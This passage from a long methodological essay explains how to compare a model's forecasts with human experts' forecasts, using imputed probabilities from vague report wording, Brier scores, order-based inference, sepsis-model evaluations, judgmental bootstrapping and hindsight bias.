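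5. Have a second coder repeat the work independently, and report how often the two agree.
6. Look up the outcome, preferably through someone who has not seen the forecast, and compute the score.

The fourth step is the least certain. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. If one reader of the officer's report chooses 60% and another chooses 80%, a model's forecast of 70% for the same event is higher than the officer's by the first reading and lower by the second.

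| Forecast | Brier score if the clinic ran out | Brier score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, "likely" read as 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Officer, "likely" read as 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Model, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the clinic ran out, the officer did better than the model under the second reading and worse under the first, so a single sentence cannot show which of them forecasts better.

The choice of reading matters less over many sentences. If the officer calls ten events likely and seven of them happen, both readings give her an average score of 0.22. In general, where *f* is the share of "likely" events that happened:

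> average Brier score = f(1 − f) + (reading − f)²

A reading 10 points from the true frequency adds only 0.01 to the score. Reading "likely" as 30% would add 0.16, which is enough to hide most differences between an expert and a model.

### Fourteen political forecasts

Lehner and colleagues tested a procedure much like this on fourteen documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and the published judgements of two US National Intelligence Estimates. They extracted 237 events and kept the original wording even when it was vague. Three people with long experience of intelligence or policy work read all the documents and imputed probabilities. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

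The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, although one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. Judging outcomes was harder. Fifty of the 237 events had no usable verdict, and when two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. If both raters are right with probability *a* and err independently, they agree in a² + (1 − a)² of cases, so 79% agreement implies that each is right about 88% of the time. Lehner and colleagues used this estimate of rater accuracy to correct their calibration figures, which changed little. Of the 51 events with an imputed probability of about 90%, raters judged that 80% had happened, and the correction raised this to 84%.

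The imputed probabilities were well calibrated, differing from observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. They discriminated poorly between events that happened, which had an average imputed probability of 74%, and events that did not, which averaged 52%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to report authors leaving out near-certainties to save space and tending to write about what will happen instead of what will not. As a result, 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 70% and 90%, a range too narrow to show much discrimination.

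A fair comparison therefore requires the model to answer the questions taken from the report.

Readers who know what happened may also shift their probabilities towards the outcome. To check for this hindsight bias, Lehner and colleagues had three of the Stratfor documents read at the start of the forecast period. The probabilities imputed from these documents discriminated better than those from documents read years later, the opposite of what hindsight bias would produce. However, the check is weak because a single document on Sudan supplied 14 of the 23 events in this group that did not happen, with an average imputed probability of 7.5%.

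### Forecasts that drop out

Mandel and Barnes studied Canadian intelligence forecasts using probabilities that the analysts had supplied themselves, so they did not need to impute any. Internal drafts carried a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast, which the unit left out of the finished reports. The scores therefore measure what the analysts meant rather than how readers understood the wording, which is what imputed probabilities capture. Many statements were still excluded from the analysis.

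| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the final analysis | 1,514 |

Two outside experts coded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded.

The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), started from 3,622 forecasts and translated verbal expressions such as "likely" into numbers. The researchers could code only 2,013 of the forecasts (56%) because the rest were worded too imprecisely.

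Losing 44% of the forecasts could bias the result in either direction. Analysts may write "could" and "might" when they know least, in which case the remaining forecasts are the easier ones and the analysts look better than they are. But a cautious analyst may also write "could" about something she privately thinks very probable, in which case the coder discards a good forecast.

The usual check is to give every uncodable forecast a probability of 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. In the first study, this raised the analysts' score from 0.074 to 0.097. The effect would be larger in the follow-up, where the full set would score about 0.15 if the codable forecasts had also scored 0.074. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports that the analysts still did much better than several guessing strategies with the uncodable forecasts set to 50%, so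 the good result doesn't depend on leaving the vague forecasts out.

A developer comparing a model with such reports should give two results, one for only the forecasts whose wording can be turned into a probability and one for all the forecasts. In the second, each vague forecast is replaced with the long-run frequency of such events, because a reader who learns nothing from "could" has little else to go on. If the model's lead is much bigger in the second result, much of its added value comes from always giving a number, and the organisation could get some of that without the model by asking its analysts to give numbers too.

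### How much accuracy is lost in words

Even a word with an agreed meaning is less precise than a number. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression would cover, then scored it again.

| Vocabulary | Median rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Median rise, superforecasters |
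|---|---|---|
| Seven terms in official US guidance | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven terms covering equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, as when analysts only write "we judge" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The average rises for superforecasters are far larger, up to 562%, but mostly because they come from dividing by small numbers. A score that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 on a question rises by 400%, although it worsens by only 0.04.

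Rounding forecasts to seven terms with fixed ranges reduces most forecasters' accuracy very little. If an office already uses such a list and its readers know the ranges, its archive is nearly as good as one with numbers. Coarser vocabularies reduce accuracy substantially, especially for the best forecasters. Comparing a model's exact percentages with words like "moderate confidence" therefore puts the experts most worth keeping at the greatest disadvantage. Rounding the model's forecasts in the same way and scoring them again would show how much of its lead comes from precision alone.

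These losses are also a minimum. Friedman and colleagues assumed that everyone reads a term at its midpoint, and real readers don't.

### Does the number come from the report or the reader?

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used imputed probabilities to compare 41 US intelligence reports with a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price serves as the probability. This one ran inside the US intelligence community and used points instead of money. The researchers drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market shared out the reports, and for each question they gave four probabilities in this order:

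1. their own forecast before reading the report
2. what the report implied
3. what the report implied in the light of later events
4. their own forecast after reading it

The market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome on average, and the imputed ones 0.416. The market had later news, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But when readers took later events into account, the error of the imputed probabilities fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions posted after the longest delays, where later news should have helped it most. Stastny and Lehner concluded that newer information explained at most part of the lead, and that the result was consistent with other evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

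Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers had to say what the report implied just after writing down their own opinions. People find it hard to put a fresh opinion aside, and the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also scored the readers' own forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market's.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
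| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Individual readers working alone were as accurate as the market before they read the report, and slightly more accurate afterwards. Mandel argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it, and that their accuracy fell when they had to guess what someone else's report meant.

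The figure of 0.150 needs checking against the data before anyone relies on it. Mandel gives its standard deviation as 0.355. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.357, and they approach that limit only if nearly all the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. The readers' first forecasts were far less extreme. The objection doesn't depend on this figure, though, because the first forecasts were already level with the market.

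In their reply, the two researchers pointed out that any two forecasts of the same events will be correlated. Someone who guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies out a weather site's forecasts will have two very similar lists, although the copying is free of bias. They therefore compared each reader's imputed probabilities with the opinions of other readers, which could not have influenced that reader's probabilities. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 with the reader's own opinions. Judging by the difference between the squares of these correlations, readers' opinions account for roughly 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities. The researchers also argued that a phrase like "fair chance" contains no correct number, and they had measured the reports as readers understood them.

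The reply is convincing on the size of the bias, although some pairs of readers had only about 20 questions in common. Mandel also found that the reports looked more accurate when the readers were better forecasters themselves, with a correlation of 0.98. But that correlation is based on only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and some may have had harder ones.

The wisdom of crowds does not explain why the market won, because individuals working alone did just as well, though the reply still calls that explanation reasonable. The market's score was also unimpressive. According to the calibration figures in Stastny and Lehner, about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0% every time would have scored about 0.18.

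The market was still more accurate than the reports as these readers understood them. This matters to a minister who has only the report, but it does not show that the reports' authors would have been less accurate than the market if someone had asked them for probabilities. Many of the questions were much more specific than the reports. In the researchers' invented example, a warning about widespread violence becomes a question about whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week, and the report's authors never gave a probability for that. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the imputed probabilities were at least 50 percentage points apart, so there was hardly a forecast to score.

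Scoring only the forecasts may also undervalue a report. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the probability the report implied, and in 32 of them the reader's forecast was more accurate. The readers had apparently learned from the analysis and drawn a better conclusion from it than its writers had. An organisation that replaced the reports with a model's probabilities would lose that analysis.

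Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking readers only what the report implies, not what they would forecast themselves. Using at least three readers for each sentence would also help, because wide disagreement among them shows that the sentence is too vague to use.

### Extracting old forecasts with language models

Coding reports by hand is slow, but language models have made it cheap to try automated coding on a large scale. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had a model grade the comments in 930 ten-year-old discussions on a technology forum, which took about an hour and cost about $58. But Karpathy told the model to use hindsight and did not check its grades against human coders, so the results do not show how accurate such grading is.

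Studies that did check the models found that they were weakest at extracting predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested o1, an older OpenAI model, on an article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in which human coders had found 14 predictions. The model missed four of them, and the number it extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs. It scored seven of the other ten the same way as the human coders.

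Expert reports are harder because many of their predictions are implicit. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) used a model to extract information from financial analysts' reports, including what each item implied about a company's earnings. Two students checked 198 passages and found that the model had handled 73% correctly.

Dates are a particular problem. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), a model extracted statements about the Australian electricity market from news articles. The researchers checked 20 articles and found at least one unsupported detail in the statements extracted from 17 of them. The model also gave the wrong time for the event in 23 of 65 statements. A wrong time can cause a correct forecast to be scored as wrong, because the deadline determines whether the event counts.

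Models do better at finding out what happened, at least when the question is clear. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolved them. A professional forecaster checked 100 of the answers and found four wrong. The forecaster also thought three questions should have been cancelled, and the system had caught only one of those. The human raters in Lehner and colleagues disagreed with each other more often, about a fifth of the time, but they had to judge vague phrases like "major driver of violence".

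Even a few wrongly recorded outcomes can distort a comparison, because they hurt a confident forecaster most. Suppose two forecasters are right about 20 events, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, but the model records one outcome wrongly. The first forecaster's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.05, and the second's only from 0.16 to 0.17.

For now, a sensible approach is to have a model draft the list of forecasts and people check the event, date and wording of each. People should also read a random sample of the reports in full, because checking only the extracted forecasts would not reveal any that the model missed.

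## Inferring what experts expected from what they ordered and allocated

Experts who wrote down no forecast, in numbers or in words, usually left a record of their decisions. A purchase order or a request for a blood test gives some indication of what the expert expected, because people buy more and test more when they expect more need. How much we can infer from it depends on what the expert stood to lose by being wrong.

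### What a yes-or-no decision shows

Suppose an aid agency can send food to a district before the rains cut the road. Sending it costs $1 million and would avoid $4 million of losses if a food crisis followed. An agency that wants to keep its average losses low should send the food when

> probability of a crisis > cost of acting / avoidable loss

which here means above 25%. If the agency sends the food, its staff presumably thought the probability was above 25%, but they may have thought 26% or 95%. If it does not, they may have thought anything from 0% to 25%.

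These ranges are too wide to give a useful Brier score. If the agency sent food and the crisis came, its score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.56. Decisions at different costs can narrow the range. An agency that acts when the cost is 10% of the avoidable loss, but not in a similar district where the cost is 40%, probably puts the risk between 10% and 40%. Without such variation, the developer can still apply the same 25% threshold to the model's probabilities and compare the resulting decisions with the agency's, although this doesn't compare the forecasts themselves.

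The inference also assumes that the staff weighed missing a famine against wasting food as the developer does. Officials who expect blame for a missed famine but none for wasted food may send food when they think the chance of famine is only 5%. A developer who assumes a threshold of 25% will then overestimate how likely they thought a famine was.

### Working back from an order

Quantities show more than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the regional pharmacist orders 1,200 units of a drug for the next quarter. Each unit short costs 4, in whatever unit the region uses to count harm, and each unit left over costs 1. One more unit saves 4 if a patient needs it and wastes 1 if nobody does. Adding units is worthwhile until the probability that demand will not exceed the order reaches

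> shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

The best order is therefore the 80th percentile of the demand the pharmacist thinks possible. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

> implied forecast = 1,200 − 0.84 × 200 ≈ 1,032

If shortage and surplus cost the same, the best order is the 50th percentile, and the same 1,200 units imply expected demand of 1,200.

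| Shortage cost to surplus cost | Standard deviation | Expected demand implied by an order of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | any | 1,200 |
| 4 to 1 | 100 | 1,116 |
| 4 to 1 | 200 | 1,032 |
| 4 to 1 | 300 | 948 |
| 9 to 1 | 200 | 944 |

These assumptions can determine whether the pharmacist or the model appears more accurate. Suppose demand turns out to be 1,100 and the model had forecast 1,020, an error of 80. If we assume costs of 4 to 1 and a standard deviation of 200, the pharmacist's error was 68, smaller than the model's, but if we assume equal costs, it was 100. The standard deviation is especially hard to estimate because it describes the pharmacist's uncertainty, which ledgers don't record. Developers usually substitute the past variability of demand, but a pharmacist who knows that an outbreak has just ended may be much more certain than that variability implies.

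Changes between orders are easier to interpret than the size of a single order. If costs and uncertainty stay the same, the gap between a pharmacist's order and the demand they expect also stays the same. An order 100 units larger then means that the pharmacist expects 100 more units of demand. A developer who doesn't know the costs can therefore subtract the average gap between orders and actual demand, then test how closely the orders followed demand. This also removes any tendency of the pharmacist to expect too much or too little, so the developer should subtract the model's average error as well.

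### Budgets, minimum shipments and politics

An order also adds to the stock already on the shelf. If the pharmacist has 300 units left, an order of 1,200 gives him 1,500, and the implied forecast rises from 1,032 to 1,332.

When an order is at a limit, it gives only an upper or lower bound on the forecast behind it. Suppose again that a unit short costs four times as much as a unit left over, that the standard deviation is 200, and that there is no stock on hand. If the budget stops at 1,000 units, an order of 1,000 shows only that the pharmacist expected demand of at least 832. If instead the supplier delivers no fewer than 1,000, an identical purchase order shows only that he expected at most 832.

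The health officer's shipment has a limit of this kind, because she receives 600 courses of the antibiotic whatever she expects. To leave as few patients short as possible, she should divide them so that each clinic has the same chance of running out. If she is equally unsure about all three clinics, her split of 300, 200 and 100 fits expectations of 320, 220 and 120 just as well as 350, 250 and 150. The split shows how much more demand she expected in one clinic than in another, but not how much she expected in total.

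Politics can distort even these differences. For example, the ministry may have promised every clinic at least 100 courses, or the officer may send the town clinic 50 extra because a councillor complained when it last ran out. The delivery note would show neither reason. An order exactly at a limit suggests this kind of distortion, and the developer should treat it as a range or leave it out. Someone has to ask the officer about adjustments that are harder to spot, such as the 50 extra courses.

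### Which traces to collect, and how to date them

| Trace | What it can show | What to check about its date |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery notes | How much the expert thought people would need | When someone first entered the order, and any later changes |
| Stock ledgers | Stock on hand at the time of the order; days with none | Whether staff wrote entries daily or at the end of the month |
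| Staffing rosters | How busy managers expected to be | The first version, before swaps for illness |
| Inspection lists | Which sites inspectors thought riskiest | When inspectors drew up the list, not when they visited |
| Spreadsheet versions | Figures that someone tried and rejected | The version history, since copying a file can reset its date |
| Emails and messages | Reasons, pressure and limits on the order | The time of sending and the time zone |
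| System logs | When someone first acted on a suspicion | Whether the time marks the request, its approval or its completion |

Inspection lists have a further problem, selective labels, because nobody learns what inspectors would have found at the sites they skipped.

An expert must have formed the expectation behind a decision by the date of that decision, so the model's information cut-off should be the same date. If a pharmacist placed an order on 3 March for delivery on 20 March, the cut-off is 3 March. If several versions of an order survive, the developer should keep them all, because the difference between the first and the last may show how the expert responded to new information.

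### When doctors already suspected sepsis

Hospitals are a good place to study when doctors first suspected an illness, because they log the time of every order. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, that regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Researchers had usually tested such models on the scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but a doctor may already have started treatment by then.

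In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took four kinds of order as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Of the 77,582 stays they examined at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of those, a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

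Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1. For each stay, they used the model's highest score up to the cut-off.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
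|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the Epic model did no better than chance before doctors acted. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says the team suspects that some of the model's data, which include antibiotics, encode doctors' suspicions. That probably explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the same cut-off. More than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 may therefore come from having to predict earlier, with less data.

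The orders show when doctors suspected sepsis, but not how strongly they suspected it. A lactate test is cheap, so a doctor may order one at a low probability of sepsis, and it was the first order in 47% of the sepsis cases. Some orders also come in preset bundles. The hospital was using the model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders. The study shows that the model could not pick out patients before doctors acted, but it did not measure how accurate the doctors were. That would have required counting how often they placed these orders for patients who never developed sepsis.

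This result is for the first version of Epic's model. The second version, released in 2022, does much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the health system.

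These figures may somewhat overstate how well the model predicts sepsis. The hospitals were already using the new alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert that leads a doctor to order both can help a patient meet that definition, and the model is then credited with predicting the case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

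Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by testing the second version while doctors could not see its scores. On the same definition of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, it was 0.75. That is hard to reconcile with the article's discussion, which reports no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. A second measure, which tends to rise with the share of patients who have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. Excluding later scores may therefore have changed which patients were in the sample, and the AUROC may have fallen partly because patients with and without sepsis were harder to tell apart in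 that group.

Evaluating the model on each patient's highest score also makes it look better than it does to ward staff who receive its alerts one by one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both ways in one hospital network, without adapting it to local data. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

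The 2024 result is therefore out of date for hospitals using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

### A formula that imitates the expert

If an expert has decided many similar cases, a developer can fit a formula that predicts the decisions. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. To model the health officer's decisions, the developer would list every past shipment to every clinic, along with what the officer knew at the time, such as last quarter's use, the rainfall and the number of people nearby. A regression then finds the weights on these factors that best reproduce the quantities she sent. Given a new quarter's data, the formula estimates what she would have sent, even if she has since left the job.

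A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scale scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the formula's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses.

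| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula imitating that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |

The typical psychologist's formula won because it was consistent. People get tired, bored or distracted, and may judge the same profile differently on different days. A formula removes that random error, but it also removes any real insight that its weights cannot express. Goldberg gives the balance between the two:

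> formula's accuracy − expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the best possible formula of this type, and Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the predictions of the formula that imitates them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what each formula leaves unexplained, so it is positive when the expert's departures from the imitating formula contain some insight. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Departing from the imitating formula therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 and insight raised it by about 0.05, so the formula was more accurate than the psychologist by just under 0.03.

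Averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists had already cancelled most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove and did slightly worse than the average. A developer can expect a smaller gain from imitating a committee than from imitating a single officer.

The advantage over individuals seems to be common but small. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* concludes that imitation improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights beat real judges. If so, much of the benefit comes from applying sensible variables consistently, and little from the expert's particular weights.

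A model that imitates an expert also copies the expert's systematic mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula reproduced their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The formula's weights showed that this was because the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear.

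A formula that stands in for a missing expert is slightly harder to beat than the expert would have been, at least where it behaves as in Goldberg's data. A developer could add random error until the formula is as inconsistent as the person, but that would overcorrect. The typical psychologist's formula would fall to about 0.24, below the psychologist's own 0.28, because random error does not reproduce the psychologist's insight. Reporting the comparison with both versions gives a range for what the model adds over the expert.

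The imitation is also a useful benchmark for a new model. The formula derived from diagnoses beat the typical psychologist by 0.16, of which consistency alone would have supplied 0.03. A new model that beats the expert but not the imitation has added only consistency, which the organisation could have got more cheaply from the imitation.

Past orders are a harder case than these ratings. The psychologists and their formulas used the same 11 numbers, but the health officer also talks to nurses, and no formula can account for a phone call that nobody recorded. A formula fitted to her shipments will also incorporate the ministry's minimum and the councillor's 50 courses as if they were part of her forecast.

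### Could any accurate beliefs justify the choices?

A researcher can test whether any weighting of the possible errors would explain an expert's decisions, instead of assuming a particular one. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops such a test and applies it to New York City judges deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. By law, these judges should consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

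The test assumes that a judge detains a defendant when the risk seems to exceed a threshold, which depends on how bad the judge thinks an unnecessary detention is compared with a missed court date. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, a judge releases some people with long records of missed dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some people with clean records, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear. If the judge's beliefs were accurate on average, the releases would imply a threshold of at least 40% and the detentions one of at most 25%, so no single threshold could explain both. Private information from the courtroom can't resolve the contradiction, because accurate beliefs about individuals must still average out to the true rate in each group.

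The test requires the researcher to assume which characteristics may change the judge's threshold. If all of them can, different thresholds for different kinds of defendant could explain almost any pattern of decisions. The researcher also needs an upper limit on how many detained people would have failed to appear, because nobody observes what they would have done if released. New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so Rambachan could estimate that limit from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

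In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each with at least 5,000. After a correction for testing many judges at once, at least 20% of them failed the test when the threshold could vary with a defendant's race and age, and at least 32% failed when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. Where the data were informative, the judges who failed had underreacted to the evidence, treating the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants as more alike than they were. The worst inconsistencies all involved defendants in the safest and riskiest fifths.

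An algorithm that decided only those extreme cases did at least as well as these judges, whatever relative weight Rambachan gave to unnecessary detention. An algorithm that decided all their cases did worse than the judges at some weights, perhaps because the judges knew something useful about the defendants in the less extreme cases.

A judge who passes the test may still be a poor forecaster, since an unusual threshold or private information could explain the choices. A judge may also fail because the researcher left out something that legitimately changes the threshold, such as a defendant's dependent children. The test also doesn't produce a probability for the judge, so a developer has nothing to score against a model's probability.

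This method needs thousands of decisions, and the health officer makes only four shipments a year. But the same reasoning can help the developer interpret her records. Suppose a shortage does equal harm at either clinic, and the ledgers show that the valley clinic ran out in most quarters while the town clinic threw away expired stock. Then either she misjudged demand or something other than demand determined the split, and the developer should ask her which before treating the delivery notes as her forecast.

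## Giving experts and models the same past cases again

Sometimes even the orders are lost, or budgets and promises constrained them so tightly that they don't reflect what anyone expected. A developer can then ask experts to make the decisions again. Suppose a ministry wants to know how well its district health officers foresee shortages, but the old delivery notes are gone. It can rebuild the file an officer had before each shipment, give it to officers who had no part in that shipment, and run the model on the same file.

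1. Choose the cases by date, such as every second shipment, before looking up how they turned out.
2. Set the information cut-off at the day the original decision became final.
3. Collect every document of certain agreed kinds that existed by then. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should do this.
4. Remove anything that people added later, including corrections and revealing file names.
5. Ask experts who did not handle the case for a forecast and for the decision they would make.
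6. Give the model the same file, and score both forecasts against the same outcome.

The experts in step 5 represent current practice, so they should have training and experience similar to those of the people who do the job. They must also not know how the past cases turned out.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Experts who know the outcome, like later readers of old reports, are prone to hindsight bias, which makes what happened seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments that measured this bias. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how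 the event had ended. Each was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

In one version of the experiment, students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, the average was 21.3% among students who had read no ending and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons across the passages, students gave an ending a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

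The second experiment repeated this with 80 students, who were told to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Being told an ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Guessers who knew the ending themselves put its probability 8.7 points higher than guessers who didn't.

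A shift of this size can reverse a comparison with a model. Suppose an officer would have given each of ten clinics a 30% chance of running out, and three did. Her Brier score would have been 0.21. If knowing the outcomes moves each probability ten points in the right direction, she gives 40% to the three clinics that ran out and 20% to the other seven, and her score falls to 0.136. A model that scored 0.17 would then appear worse than the officer, although its forecasts were better than the ones she would have made without knowing the outcomes.

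The size of hindsight bias in working experts is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The database records the other two as failed replications. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every expert's answers, and has to hide the outcomes from the experts instead.

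### Why not ask the person who made the decision?

Asking the officer who loaded the truck what she thought at the time is the weakest of the available methods. She knows how the quarter ended, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling her to disregard the outcome would help little. She may also want to look as if she saw the shortage coming.

Asking the health officer to remember her forecast is no safer. Fischhoff describes another study in which people gave probabilities for possible events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their own numbers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Unlike them, the health officer never wrote down a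 number, so she would have to reconstruct a forecast that she may never have put into figures.

She is still the best source on what the file should contain. She can say which clinics sent her stock counts and whom she usually called, preferably before anyone reminds her how that quarter went.

### Hiding the outcome from experts

The same experiments are a reason to keep the outcome from whoever compiles the file. Fischhoff's students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who had read that the British won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. A compiler who knows that the border clinic ran out may likewise include a letter about a damaged bridge and leave out ten routine letters, which gives the model and everyone who reads the file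 a hint about the outcome.

Experts may also recognise a case. To make this less likely, the developer can rename the clinics and move all dates by a whole number of years, which keeps the seasons intact. Experts from another region are also less likely to have heard what happened. Decoys, which are cases that ended uneventfully, keep experts from predicting a shortage just because the case was chosen. They should appear about as often as uneventful cases do in real work, because otherwise experts who rely on their sense of how common shortages are will make worse forecasts.

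In a separate series of five experiments, Fischhoff found that setting an event in the past rather than the future did not change how likely people thought its outcomes were. This suggests that an expert who doesn't know the outcome can treat an old case like a new one. But the students were judging events he had chosen for their obscurity, and the experiments did not test whether disguise and decoys keep an outcome from people who work in the field. A developer can check this by asking each expert at the end whether they recognised the case and what they think happened, then scoring the forecasts again without the recognised cases.

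Hiding place names and using officers from elsewhere both exclude local knowledge, such as the fact that the valley road floods every April. Both safeguards therefore make the experts look worse than the people who do the job. Officers from a neighbouring district may be the best compromise, since they know the roads and the rains but probably not what happened to one clinic's antibiotics.

### Doctors who would have treated seven hours earlier

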